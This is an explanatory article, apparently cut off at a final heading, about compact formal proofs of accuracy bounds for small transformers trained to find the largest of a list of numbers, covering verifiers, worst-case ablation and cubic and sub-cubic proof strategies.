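# Compact formal proofs about the behavior of small trained neural networks

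## What it means to prove something about a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. People usually judge a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. For some very small networks, researchers have met a stricter standard by proving that the network's accuracy on a task is at least a certain value. They do this by working out from the weights how the network arrives at its answers, and using that knowledge in the proof. The proof is compact if checking it takes less computation than running the network on every possible input.

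*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method and tries it on small transformers trained to name the largest number in a short list. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the vocabulary comes from the 2024 paper.

### Inside the network

These networks take a short list of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model a token is a piece of a word, and in the simplest case it is a whole number from 0 to 63. The network turns each token into a vector by looking up a row in a table of weights, passes the vectors through one or more layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the largest logit. It gets an input right when the correct answer's logit is larger than each of the others, so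 a proof about accuracy has to prove a great many of these inequalities.

A ReLU layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, replaces every negative entry of the result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer would be easy to analyze without the zeroing step, because the two matrices could be multiplied into one. The zeroing makes the layer act differently depending on which entries are negative, and if the intermediate vector has a hundred entries, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of negative and positive.

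An attention layer moves information between positions in the list. For a given position, it computes a score for each position it may draw from, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to one. The layer then outputs an average of the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, weighted by these proportions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) summarizes the standard design, in which attention mixes information across tokens, the other layers work on each token separately, and both kinds add their output to a running vector. Because the outputs are added, the logits of a network with a single attention layer are a sum of contributions from separate routes through the network, and one can study each route alone.

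Suppose we multiply out the matrices behind the attention scores and find that the score rises steadily with the size of the number being attended to and hardly depends on anything else. Suppose also that the matrices leading from a token to the logits mainly raise that token's own logit. Together these findings describe an algorithm that attends to the largest number and copies it. Such an account, read off the weights, is a mechanistic interpretation. It is always approximate, because trained matrices also contain small leftovers that fit no pattern. Plots and experiments can make an interpretation convincing despite these leftovers, but a proof has to account for them.

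### The theorem, and the two parts of its proof

Write $M$ for the network, $D$ for a probability distribution over inputs $t$ and their correct labels $l$, and $f$ for a score that compares the label with the output. Every theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \;\ge\; b .$$

The theorem means that the expected score is at least $b$. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $D$ gives every input the same probability, then accuracy is at least $b$. The theorem can also use other scores and distributions. It applies to a network with fixed weights, regardless of how they were trained.

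The proof has a computational part and an argument. The computational part, $C$, is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument, $Q$, establishes that this number is a valid bound for any weights whatever:

$$\text{for every network } M',\quad C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M'(t))\big].$$

Running $C$ on the actual network then gives $b = C(M)$, and the theorem follows. A program with this property is a verifier.

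The words "for every network" carry much of the weight. An interpretation guides the person who designs $C$, but $Q$ nowhere assumes that the interpretation is true. If it is false, $C$ returns a low number, perhaps zero, and the theorem is correct but useless. A bound such as "accuracy is at least 0%" is vacuous. Mistakes of understanding thus make the bound worse and never make it wrong. In practice, as Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, $C$ is a function in the programming library PyTorch and $Q$ is an argument on paper, though both could go into a proof assistant. (Rounding in floating-point arithmetic leaves a further gap between the two.)

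The complete proof is $Q$ together with the trace of $C$, the record of every arithmetic step that $C$ performed on these particular weights. The trace makes up nearly all of the proof's length. $Q$ is a text of fixed size, and Gross and colleagues reason that the list of weights alone is much longer than any reasonable $Q$. That slightly overstates the difference for their smallest network, which has 8,320 weights, but even there the shortest traces that yield a worthwhile bound run to about two million operations. They therefore define proof length as the amount of computation needed to run $C$, which they report both as a count of floating-point operations and as a rate of growth as the network and its inputs get larger. They measure the quality of the bound by its tightness, $b$ divided by the true accuracy.

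Proof length counts only the work of checking a proof, just as the length of a published mathematical proof does not include the years of failed attempts. One example from the paper is the singular value decomposition, a way of factoring a matrix that exposes its main directions. Computing the factors takes some work, but the paper counts only the work of confirming that they have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix. It also leaves out any computer search and the months a researcher spends studying the network. In some formal systems a short text can stand for a very long calculation, so Gross and colleagues admit only systems in which checking time grows in proportion to length. For any other system, they would measure the length of the checker's execution trace instead.

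### The straight line that a proof has to beat

Two proofs are always available. The null proof uses a verifier that ignores the weights and returns zero, so it has almost no length, but its bound is vacuous. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact, and $Q$ is trivial because the two sides of the inequality are equal by definition, but it is the longest proof in regular use.

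For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Gross estimated that running the network on all of them takes a minute or a minute and a half. Somebody who wants a shorter proof without learning anything about the network can stop early. Checking half of the inputs (8,388,608) proves a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50%, because the network might get all the unchecked ones wrong. Checking one input proves at most about 0.000006%. If the proof lists only inputs that the network answers correctly, a plot of bound against length rises in a straight line from the null proof to the true accuracy and then goes flat, as Filan and Gross worked out in their conversation. Picking out those inputs doesn't add to the proof's length, because it is part of finding the proof.

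The line shows the bound that a proof can reach with a given amount of computation by checking inputs one at a time, which requires no understanding of the network. A proof is evidence of understanding only if it lies above the line, meaning that it gives a better bound with the same amount of computation.

A proof can do better by settling many inputs with one calculation. For example, there are 51³ − 50³ = 7,651 lists whose last number is 20 and whose largest is 50. If a single calculation shows that the network is right even in the worst case within this group, the proof gains all 7,651 inputs at once, about 0.046% of the total. If the calculation fails, all of them count as wrong, including those the network gets right. The method therefore depends on grouping inputs that the network handles in the same way, and identifying them requires knowing something about how the network works.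 According to Gross, such proofs can exist because a network that generalizes does not treat every input as a special case.

On a task of this size, a proof can easily lie above the line, since one that takes a thousandth of the computation of brute force only needs a bound above 0.1%. Comparing proofs of similar length is more informative, because the tighter bound reflects the better interpretation. Gross thinks that a proof about as long as a single run of the network can hardly do better than check one input, which would put some of the space above the line out of reach, however well the network is understood.

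The need for short proofs is clearer with longer lists, because each extra number multiplies the operations required for brute force by at least 64. For lists of twenty, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### Worst-case values for whatever the interpretation leaves out

Interpretability researchers commonly test an interpretation by ablation. They take the parts of the network that are unimportant according to the interpretation, overwrite them with zeros, average values, or values from another input, and check whether the network still performs well. If it does, that is evidence for the interpretation, but other replacement values might have reduced performance more.

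Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that hurt performance most. If the network still answers correctly, it also answers correctly with its actual values. Suppose that on some group of inputs the explained part of the network puts the correct logit 5 ahead of every other logit, and the unexplained part can change any of these leads by at most 3. The correct logit then leads by at least 2, which proves the network correct on that group even if nobody knows what the unexplained part does. With a second unexplained part of the same range, the worst-case lead becomes 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the verifier must count the group as wrong. The two parts may well cancel in the trained network, or never reach their extremes on the same input, but the proof can use such a fact only if somebody has proved it.

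Finding the exact worst case could take as long as brute force. The paper avoids this by enlarging the set of inputs to include some that cannot occur, such as one on which attention splits one way over the tokens and another way over their positions. A bound that holds on the larger set also holds for every real input. The enlargement is chosen so that the worst case always sits at one of a few boundary inputs. $Q$ contains the proof that checking these few is enough for any network of the given design, so $C$ only has to evaluate them using the particular network's weights. The resulting bound is somewhat looser, since the impossible inputs can be worse than any real one.

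### Sampling, PAC-Bayes bounds and local robustness

Random sampling is a better choice than proof for anyone who only needs a good estimate of average accuracy, because it takes much less computation. Suppose a network answers 10,000 randomly drawn lists of four without a mistake. If its true accuracy were below 99.86%, the chance of such a run would be less than one in a million. Used as a proof, the same 10,000 runs would establish only that the accuracy is at least 0.06%.

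Sampling cannot show whether the network is right on a given input outside the sample. An accuracy of 99.86% leaves room for more than 23,000 wrong answers, and the sample doesn't show where they are, whereas a proof by groups identifies whole groups in which every input is right. Filan objected that a bound on average accuracy is of little help to someone who fears a rare disaster. Gross answered that, because the proof bounds each group separately, one can reweight the groups without changing the proof strategy, though the resulting bound may be much worse. He was also open to combining the methods, using proofs for the structured parts of a network and random sampling for the rest.

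PAC-Bayes bounds, which come from learning theory, are also statistical. One fixes a distribution π over networks before seeing any data, then trains on $n$ random examples to get a distribution ρ concentrated around the trained network. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical bound. With high probability over the draw of the training data, the average error of networks drawn from ρ exceeds their average training error by at most roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)/2n}$, where KL measures how far ρ has moved from π. Gross and colleagues say their work differs from this tradition because they bound one particular network rather than a training procedure.

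According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), PAC-Bayes and related bounds now give non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of parameters, far larger than any model covered by a compact proof. Many of these bounds hold only for a randomized or compressed version of the trained network, such as the language model LLaMA 2 with its weights cut to two bits each, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds trained models without modifying them. PAC-Bayes bounds still differ from compact proofs in that they can fail if the draw of the data was unlucky, and obtaining them doesn't require knowing how the network computes anything.

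Most formal verification of neural networks concerns robustness around a single input, such as proving that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. The field is established enough to hold a regular competition, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on its sixth edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner and Althoff apply this approach to language models. They build a region around one sentence, containing every version of it with words swapped for synonyms, and certify how far a simplified, interpretable stand-in for a layer can depart from the original anywhere in that region. They work layer by layer because the verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. As with a compact proof, the guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, but it covers only the neighborhood of one sentence. A compact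 proof covers the whole input distribution, which usually requires examining the network's weights as well as its architecture.

### From getting proofs to measuring understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, provided initial support and advice. ARC's post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the paper in June 2024, describes the hope of understanding a network well enough to verify that it will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. In the same post, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and values the work as a starting point for developing estimates that carry no guarantee.

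Gross came from software verification; during his doctorate he worked on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites. He told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and then "morphed" into a way of grading interpretations. Proofs turned out to be very hard to get, while the lessons for interpretability were usable at once. The change must have come early, because the subtitle of Gross's February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, already described proof size as a metric of understanding. Eight months later, the slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) were subtitled "Measuring Quality of Understanding with a Compression-Based Metric" and listed guarantees last among the reasons for wanting such a metric.

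The argument for such a metric is that others are easy to game. If the only test of an explanation is whether it matches the network's behavior, the best explanation is the network itself, which matches perfectly and explains nothing. Measuring proof length rules this out, because running the whole network is the brute-force proof and counts as a long one. Measuring tightness rules out short explanations that are not true of these weights. The work of finding the proof isn't counted, so the score does not depend on who or what produced the explanation. Gross had in mind AI systems that interpret other AI systems, whose explanations people would otherwise have to take on trust.

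A proof that a network is at least 40% accurate is too weak for someone who wants a guarantee, but it can still be used to measure how well the network is understood, and here it indicates a poor understanding. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-authored, even outlines a proof that its authors do not expect to give any useful bound for the full model, and studies the sizes of the error terms instead.

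Researchers disagree about whether a loose bound always means poor understanding. Gross and colleagues claim that the difficulties in the proofs "are in fact challenges in understanding networks". ARC attributes them to the notion of proof, which has to allow for every way that parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with how it gets its answers. On that view, an interpretation could cover everything that matters and still yield a loose bound. Gross and colleagues partly concede this, since they suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why small errors don't accumulate.

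## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers: the model and its first short proof

To test the method, Gross and colleagues chose the simplest task they could, which was to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with repeats allowed. They wanted to compare every other bound with the exact accuracy, which the brute-force proof gives, and four numbers was the longest list for which they could run that proof.

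### The network

The network is a transformer with one attention layer, which has a single head and so computes one set of attention scores. It has no ReLU layer, biases or normalization, and its vectors have 32 entries. The 8,320 weights make up an embedding table $E$ with a row for each of the 64 numbers, a table $P$ with a row for each of the four positions, the attention head's four 32 × 32 matrices $W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$, and a matrix $U$ that turns the final vector into 64 logits.

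The last number is one of the four candidates. Because the network outputs its answer at the last position, that number also supplies the query, the vector the attention head uses to score all four positions. Below, $q$ is the last number and $m$ is the largest, and they may be equal.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each with a different random seed. Each network trained on 384,000 random lists, under 2.5% of all possible ones. Training a network took less than an hour on a single processor. The networks' average accuracy is 0.9992, so a typical one gets about 13,000 of the 16,777,216 lists wrong. The researchers interpreted one network closely and then took the same measurements on all 151. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below are averages over all 151.

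### Five tables that determine every answer

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the 4 × 64 matrix that marks, with a single 1 in each row, which number stands at each position. Let $x_q$ and $P_q$ be the last rows of $\mathbf{x}$ and $P$. Written out in full, the logits are

$$\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(x_qE+P_q)\,W_QW_K^{\top}(\mathbf{x}E+P)^{\top}}{\sqrt{32}}\right)\cdot(\mathbf{x}E+P)\,W_VW_OU \;+\; (x_qE+P_q)\,U .$$

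The formula has three parts. The expression inside the softmax is the QK circuit, which sets how much attention each position gets. The factor after the dot is the OV circuit, which sets what each position contributes to the logits if it gets attention. The last term is the direct path, which carries the last number to the logits, bypassing the attention head.

The weights don't change from one list to the next, so one can multiply the matrices together in advance. Gross and colleagues first separate the effect of a number from the effect of its position. They add the average of the four position vectors to every number's vector and keep only the deviations from that average as the position part. The products are five tables, whose names spell out the matrices that went into them:

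| Table | Size | Meaning of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | attention score of a number $t$ when the last number is $q$ |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | correction to that score for position $i$ |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | what full attention to the number $t$ adds to the logit of $j$ |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | what full attention to position $i$ adds to the logit of $j$, whatever number is there |
| EU | 64 × 64 | what the last number $q$ adds to the logit of $j$ along the direct path |

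Together they hold 12,800 entries. To get the network's output on any list, one looks up the scores, applies the softmax to get four proportions $\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_3$, and adds:

$$\ell_j=\sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i\big(\mathrm{EVOU}[t_i,j]+\mathrm{PVOU}[i,j]\big)+\mathrm{EU}[q,j].$$

So far this is only bookkeeping. It holds for any network of this design, including an untrained one.

### Attend to the largest number and copy it

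The clearest pattern is in EQKE. Its singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of layers, each the product of one column and one row, with a singular value that measures the layer's size. The first singular value is about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the table is very nearly a single layer (close to rank one). Each entry is then roughly a factor for the last number times a factor for the number that receives the score. The factor for the last number is almost constant, while the other rises steadily with the size of the number that receives the score.

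After the division by $\sqrt{32}$, the score rises by 1.236 on average each time the number increases by one. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, a number gets $e^{1.236}\approx 3.44$ times as much attention as the number one below it. It gets about 12 times as much as a number two below it, and about 480 times as much as a number five below it.

Position hardly matters. The entries of EQKP average 0.31 on the same scale, a quarter of the difference made by one step in number size. When Gross and colleagues set all of EQKP to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

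EVOU has large positive entries on its diagonal, so attention to a number mainly raises that number's own logit. On average, an off-diagonal entry is about 22 below the diagonal entry in its row. The exceptions are the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, whose rows have a larger entry off the diagonal. These exceptions matter little, because the maximum is that small only when all four numbers are, which is true of just 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, or 0.014% of the total.

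PVOU is negligible, and the entries of EU are small, about 2.5 in size. EU faintly favors large numbers regardless of the last number, which makes sense because large numbers are more often the maximum. It also slightly favors the last number itself.

These measurements support the interpretation that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. They also indicate that lists with another number close to the maximum should be hard. When the maximum is 40 and no other number is above 30, nearly all the attention goes to 40. If the list also contains 39, more than a fifth of the attention goes to 39, which raises the logit for 39 and makes it compete with 40.

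### Cases made of three numbers

Gross told Filan that he looks for proofs by fixing their length first. For example, he decides that the work may grow only with the cube of the vocabulary size, then asks which distinctions between inputs fit within that limit. A cubic limit allows one case for each combination of three numbers, which in this proof are the largest number, the last number, and one other.

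A list is a pure sequence if it contains at most one distinct value besides its largest number and its last number. For instance, (17, 17, 40, 22) is pure, but (3, 17, 40, 22) is not. The proof's central claim is that the network's behavior on pure sequences limits how badly it can do on all other lists.

Take a wrong answer $j$ and consider its logit minus the correct one, $\Delta_j=\ell_j-\ell_m$. The network is right exactly when $\Delta_j$ is negative for every wrong $j$. Like the logits, this difference is a sum of three contributions:

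$$\Delta_j=\big(\mathrm{EU}[q,j]-\mathrm{EU}[q,m]\big)+\sum_i\alpha_i w_i+\sum_i\alpha_i v_{t_i},$$

where $w_i=\mathrm{PVOU}[i,j]-\mathrm{PVOU}[i,m]$ and $v_t=\mathrm{EVOU}[t,j]-\mathrm{EVOU}[t,m]$. The direct path contributes a known amount once $m$, $q$ and $j$ are fixed. The second contribution is a weighted average of the four $w_i$, so it is at most the largest of them. Using that maximum amounts to pretending that, for this one term, all attention goes to the worst position. No real input behaves this way, but the $w_i$ are so small that the pretense costs little.

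The same shortcut would not work for the third contribution. If the proof assumed that all attention went to the worst number, none would be left for the maximum, and the network would fail on nearly every input under that assumption. Gross and colleagues note that the bound would be 0%. The proof has to consider each number's effect on the logits together with its share of attention.

### Why pure sequences are the worst case

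Keep the largest number, the last number and their positions fixed, and let the remaining positions hold any smaller numbers. Write $a_t$ for the attention score of the number $t$ and $b_i$ for the correction for position $i$, both after division by $\sqrt{32}$. If every free position holds the same number $t$, the third contribution is

$$s(t)=\frac{g+f\,e^{a_t}v_t}{h+f\,e^{a_t}},\qquad f=\sum_{i\ \text{free}}e^{b_i},$$

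where $g$ and $h$ collect the terms from the fixed positions. If the free positions hold different numbers $t_i$, set $\theta_i=e^{b_i}/f$, so that the $\theta_i$ add up to one. The contribution becomes

$$s=\frac{\sum_i\theta_i\,(g+f\,e^{a_{t_i}}v_{t_i})}{\sum_i\theta_i\,(h+f\,e^{a_{t_i}})} .$$

This is an average of the pure values $s(t_i)$ with positive weights $\theta_i(h+f e^{a_{t_i}})$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Therefore, if $\Delta_j$ is negative on every pure sequence made by filling the free positions with copies of one number from the list, it is negative on the list itself.

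Gross and colleagues prove the same fact with a longer proof. They take two free positions with different numbers $x$ and $y$, compare the list with the versions where both positions hold $x$ or both hold $y$, and show that one replacement raises the score whenever the other lowers it. They call this property convexity because the score's extremes lie at the corners of the space of possible lists. A list's adjacent pure sequences are the pure sequences that have the same largest and last numbers as the list and otherwise contain only numbers from it.

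The order of the first three numbers still matters slightly because of the corrections $b_i$. Suppose a pure sequence has $c$ copies of a smaller number $t'$ in the first three positions and $m$ in the rest of them. The order affects the score only through the sum of $e^{b_i}$ over the positions that $t'$ occupies. The score is a ratio of two linear functions of that sum, so it either only rises or only falls as the sum grows. Its extremes therefore occur when $t'$ occupies the positions with the highest corrections or those with the lowest. The verifier computes the score for both orders and keeps the worse one.

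The verifier uses the five tables to determine whether the particular network passes, and none of these steps assumes that the network attends to large numbers or copies anything.

### The list (3, 17, 40, 22)

Here the largest number is 40, the last is 22, and the two free positions hold 3 and 17. The verifier checks the pure sequences (3, 3, 40, 22) and (17, 17, 40, 22), each in its worst order, and counts the original list as correct only if both pass.

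With typical values they should pass easily. After 40, the number that gets the most attention is the last one, 22. It is 18 below 40 and gets about one part in 4.6 billion as much attention, so the attention head contributes almost exactly the EVOU row for 40. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied closely, the correct logit leads every other logit in its row by at least 7 on about 96% of lists. Two entries of EU, each about 2.5 in size, could reduce that lead by 5 if they had opposite signs. That would leave a lead of about 2, so $\Delta_j$ would be negative for every wrong $j$ and the list would count.

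The verifier fixes the largest number, the last number and the number $c$ of free positions, meaning those among the first three that hold smaller numbers. It then tests each possible $t'$ once, instead of checking lists such as (3, 17, 40, 22) individually. If $n$ of them pass, the model is correct on every list whose free positions hold only passing numbers. There are $\binom{3}{c}n^c$ such lists, where the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the free positions.

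For a maximum of 40 and a last number of 22, at least one of the first three numbers must be 40, so $c$ is 0, 1 or 2. If all forty smaller numbers pass, the proof covers 1 + 3·40 + 3·40² = 4,921 lists, which is every list with this maximum and last number (41³ − 40³). The verifier needs to check only 1 + 40 + 40 = 81 cases to cover them. Over all choices of maximum and last number, 178,816 cases cover all 16,777,216 lists.

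A failure affects more than the sequence that fails. In the sequence (39, 39, 40, 22), the two 39s together get about 37% of the attention and 40 gets most of the rest. If the row for 39 puts its own logit 22 ahead of the logit for 40, an average lead, it contributes about 8 to the wrong answer, 39. If the row for 40 has an equally large lead, it contributes about 14 to the right answer, 40, and the case passes, at least before the direct path is included. If its lead is only 7, it contributes about 4, and the case fails.

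Removing 39 from the passing numbers for $c=2$ lowers the count from 3·40² to 3·39², a loss of 237 lists. Only three of these are orderings of the failing pure sequence. The other 234 pair a 39 with a smaller number, as in (3, 39, 40, 22), where 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the network may well be right. The proof can't count these lists as correct because it established correctness only for mixtures of passing numbers.

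### What makes each case cheap

Most of the saving comes from the tables. The verifier multiplies the matrices once, stores the results, and looks up what it needs, whereas running the network means multiplying vectors by matrices for each list. Only a small part of the saving comes from having about 94 times fewer cases than lists.

One obstacle remains. Each case involves 63 possible wrong answers, and going through them separately in each case would push the cost from the cube of the vocabulary size to the fourth power. The verifier avoids this with a further concession to the worst case. For the direct path, it finds the most harmful wrong answer for each pair of largest and last number, and stores the result. For the attention head, it does the same for each pair of largest number and attended number. It then adds the stored values, as though the direct path could favor 12 while the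 attention head favored 39. The real $\Delta_j$ uses the same $j$ throughout and can only be lower. (When there are no smaller numbers among the first three, the cases are few enough to treat each wrong answer exactly.)

After this preparation, each case requires little more than a softmax over four scores and a weighted sum. If $v$ is the vocabulary size and $k$ is the length of the list, the total work grows as $v^3k^2$. The work for brute force grows as $v^{k+1}kd$, where $d$ is the width of the vectors.

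### The bound, and how much understanding it took

On average over the 151 networks, the cubic proof establishes an accuracy of at least 0.953, with a standard deviation of 0.009. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations. Brute force gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992, but takes 2⁴⁷ operations by the paper's count, about four million times as many.

The second figure looks too high. It implies some eight million operations per list, but adding up the matrix multiplications in a network of this size gives about 65,000, for a total near 2⁴⁰. An earlier version of the results, in the blog post that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) published alongside the paper under the same title, also gives 2⁴⁰. The cubic proof needs far less computation than either total. At 65,000 operations per list, the same amount of computation would run the network on only 512 lists, which would prove an accuracy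 of at most 0.003%.

The difference between 0.9992 and 0.953 comes from about 770,000 lists that a typical network answers correctly but that the proof does not count as correct because of its worst-case assumptions. ARC has produced an estimate for the same network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The result is much closer to the true accuracy, but it is no longer guaranteed.

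The proof uses little of the interpretation. In his conversation with Filan, Gross said that one insight is enough to avoid the exponential growth of brute force, namely that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number and everything else is an error term. The proof doesn't use the fact that this number is the maximum, or the findings that EQKE is nearly rank one and that attention rises steadily with size. Within each path it is still a kind of brute force, because it goes through the table entries one by one. Subcubic proofs try to replace those tables with simpler descriptions.

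The interpretation helps explain why the bound is high. If a network had the same three paths but spread its attention evenly, the same verifier would return a poor bound. A high bound from this proof is therefore evidence that the network relies on one number at a time, though it doesn't explain how the attention scores arise.

The same verifier also works on all 151 networks without further study. Writing $Q$ was the laborious part. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies having to write such proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

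### Longer lists

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the list. The cubic proof covers all 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ lists of twenty numbers with about 1.6 million cases, because a longer list only adds more possible values of $c$ for each choice of three numbers.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 604 further networks, 151 for each of four settings. Three settings keep the vocabulary of 64 and use lists of five, ten or twenty numbers, and the fourth uses lists of ten with a vocabulary of 128. They estimated the accuracy of all these networks by sampling, because running the brute-force proof is infeasible.

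| Length of list | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Operations, cubic | Operations, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 2³¹ | 2⁹⁶ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

Going from four numbers to twenty makes the cubic proof about sixteen times longer. The computation finishes in under two minutes for lists of five, ten and twenty numbers from the vocabulary of 64. The bound falls by seven percentage points, while the true accuracy hardly changes.

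The construction of the proof suggests two reasons why the bound falls for longer lists. When a number fails the test, the proof excludes every list that has that number in a free position, and longer lists are more likely to contain it. The tests also get harder, because a pure sequence of twenty can hold eighteen copies of the runner-up, which draw attention away from a single copy of the maximum. If attention still grew by a factor of only 3.44 per step, eighteen copies of 39 would together get about five times as much attention as one 40, and the bound for twenty numbers would probably be far below 0.884. Networks trained on longer lists presumably learn to separate neighboring numbers more sharply.

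## Shorter proofs for the same transformer, and the noise that limits them

To shorten the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues wrote 100 strategies that replace some of its table lookups with simpler descriptions. These strategies give a good bound only if the descriptions are nearly true of the trained network. The researchers call them sub-cubic because the verifier's work grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. The verifier therefore can't loop over triples of numbers, or over all 64 logits for each pair of numbers, which would take just as much work.

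The 100 strategies combine three choices: ten ways to bound the part of the attention scores that a simple description leaves out, five ways to handle the direct path, and whether to use an averaging trick called mean+diff. All 100 group the lists in the same way.

### Treating all sufficiently small numbers alike

The cubic proof tests every smaller number separately for each pair of largest and last number. The sub-cubic proofs instead choose a gap and group together all numbers at least that far below the largest. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 22 and the gap is 3. The verifier searches the numbers from 0 to 37 for the one that would harm the logits most if the network attended to it, and separately for the one that draws the most attention. It then runs one test on a hypothetical number with both of these worst-case properties.

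If the network passes, the proof counts as correct every list with this largest and last number whose remaining numbers are each either 40 or at most 37. This includes (3, 17, 40, 22) but not (3, 39, 40, 22), which the proof counts as wrong even if the network answers it correctly.

The grouping loses few lists because attention falls off quickly. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied closely, full attention to a smaller number typically shifts the difference between two logits by up to 43. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it could contribute about 13 to a wrong answer, more than the right answer's usual lead of 7. A number three below the largest could contribute only 1.1, and a number four below only 0.3, so it hardly matters which small number the list contains. The gaps for this network mostly lie between 1 and 5, and relying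 on them loses about 6.9% of all lists.

The researchers used a program to search for a suitable gap for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. The search takes longer than the brute-force proof, but it doesn't count toward proof length because the proof contains only the finished table of gaps, which the verifier checks. A badly chosen gap lowers the bound but doesn't make it false.

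### The mean+diff trick

Each test also has to allow for the wrong answer that comes closest to beating the correct one. Let $x$ be the last number, $y$ a wrong answer and $z$ the largest number. Let $f(x,y)$ be the correct answer's lead over $y$ from the direct path, and $g(y,z)$ its lead from the attention head. (In the real network, the direct path's contribution also depends on $z$, and handling this takes a further worst-case assumption.) The verifier needs the smallest total lead, $\min_y[f(x,y)+g(y,z)]$, for every pair of $x$ and $z$. Computing it exactly means trying every $y$ for every pair, so the work grows cubically.

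One shortcut, familiar from the cubic proof, is to minimize $f$ over $y$ for each $x$, minimize $g$ over $y$ for each $z$, and add the two results, even though the two minima may belong to different wrong answers. The mean+diff trick loses less. Let $\bar f(y)$ be the average of $f(x,y)$ over all $x$. Adding and subtracting this average changes nothing, so

$$\min_y\big[f(x,y)+g(y,z)\big]=\min_y\big[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)+f(x,y)-\bar f(y)\big]$$

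$$\ge\;\min_y\big[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)\big]+\min_y\big[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the minima. The first term in the last line depends only on $z$, and the second only on $x$. The verifier can compute each once, store the results, and add two stored numbers for each pair, so the total work is quadratic.

Here is an invented example with two last numbers, two largest numbers and two wrong answers, A and B:

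| | Lead over A | Lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ for last number $x_1$ | 6 | −4 |
| $f$ for last number $x_2$ | 5 | −2 |
| average $\bar f$ | 5.5 | −3 |
| $g$ for largest number $z_1$ | −3 | 7 |
| $g$ for largest number $z_2$ | −2 | 6 |

For the pair $x_1, z_1$, the correct answer leads A by 6 − 3 = 3 and leads B by −4 + 7 = 3. Taking separate minima gives −4 − 3 = −7, because it adds the direct path's entry for B to the attention head's entry for A. With mean+diff, the smallest entry of $\bar f+g$ for $z_1$ is 5.5 − 3 = 2.5, and the smallest entry of $f-\bar f$ for $x_1$ is −4 + 3 = −1, so the bound is 1.5.

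| Pair | Exact lead | Separate minima | Mean+diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, z_1$ | 3 | −7 | 1.5 |
| $x_1, z_2$ | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| $x_2, z_1$ | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| $x_2, z_2$ | 3 | −4 | 2.5 |

With separate minima the verifier would have to count all four pairs as wrong, and with mean+diff it can count all four as right.

Gross and colleagues state the trick for a single minimum over $x$, $y$ and $z$ together. One can find that minimum exactly with just as little computation by minimizing over $x$ and over $z$ separately for each $y$. The trick helps only because the verifier needs a result for each pair.

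Subtracting the average row works well when the rows of $f$ are similar. If they aren't, the bound is still valid but can be worse than the one from separate minima. In the trained networks, the rows of EU, the direct-path table, are similar because the direct path favors large numbers whatever the last number is. One can also subtract a different summary of the rows, such as the table's leading singular direction.

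### Replacing a table with one row and one column

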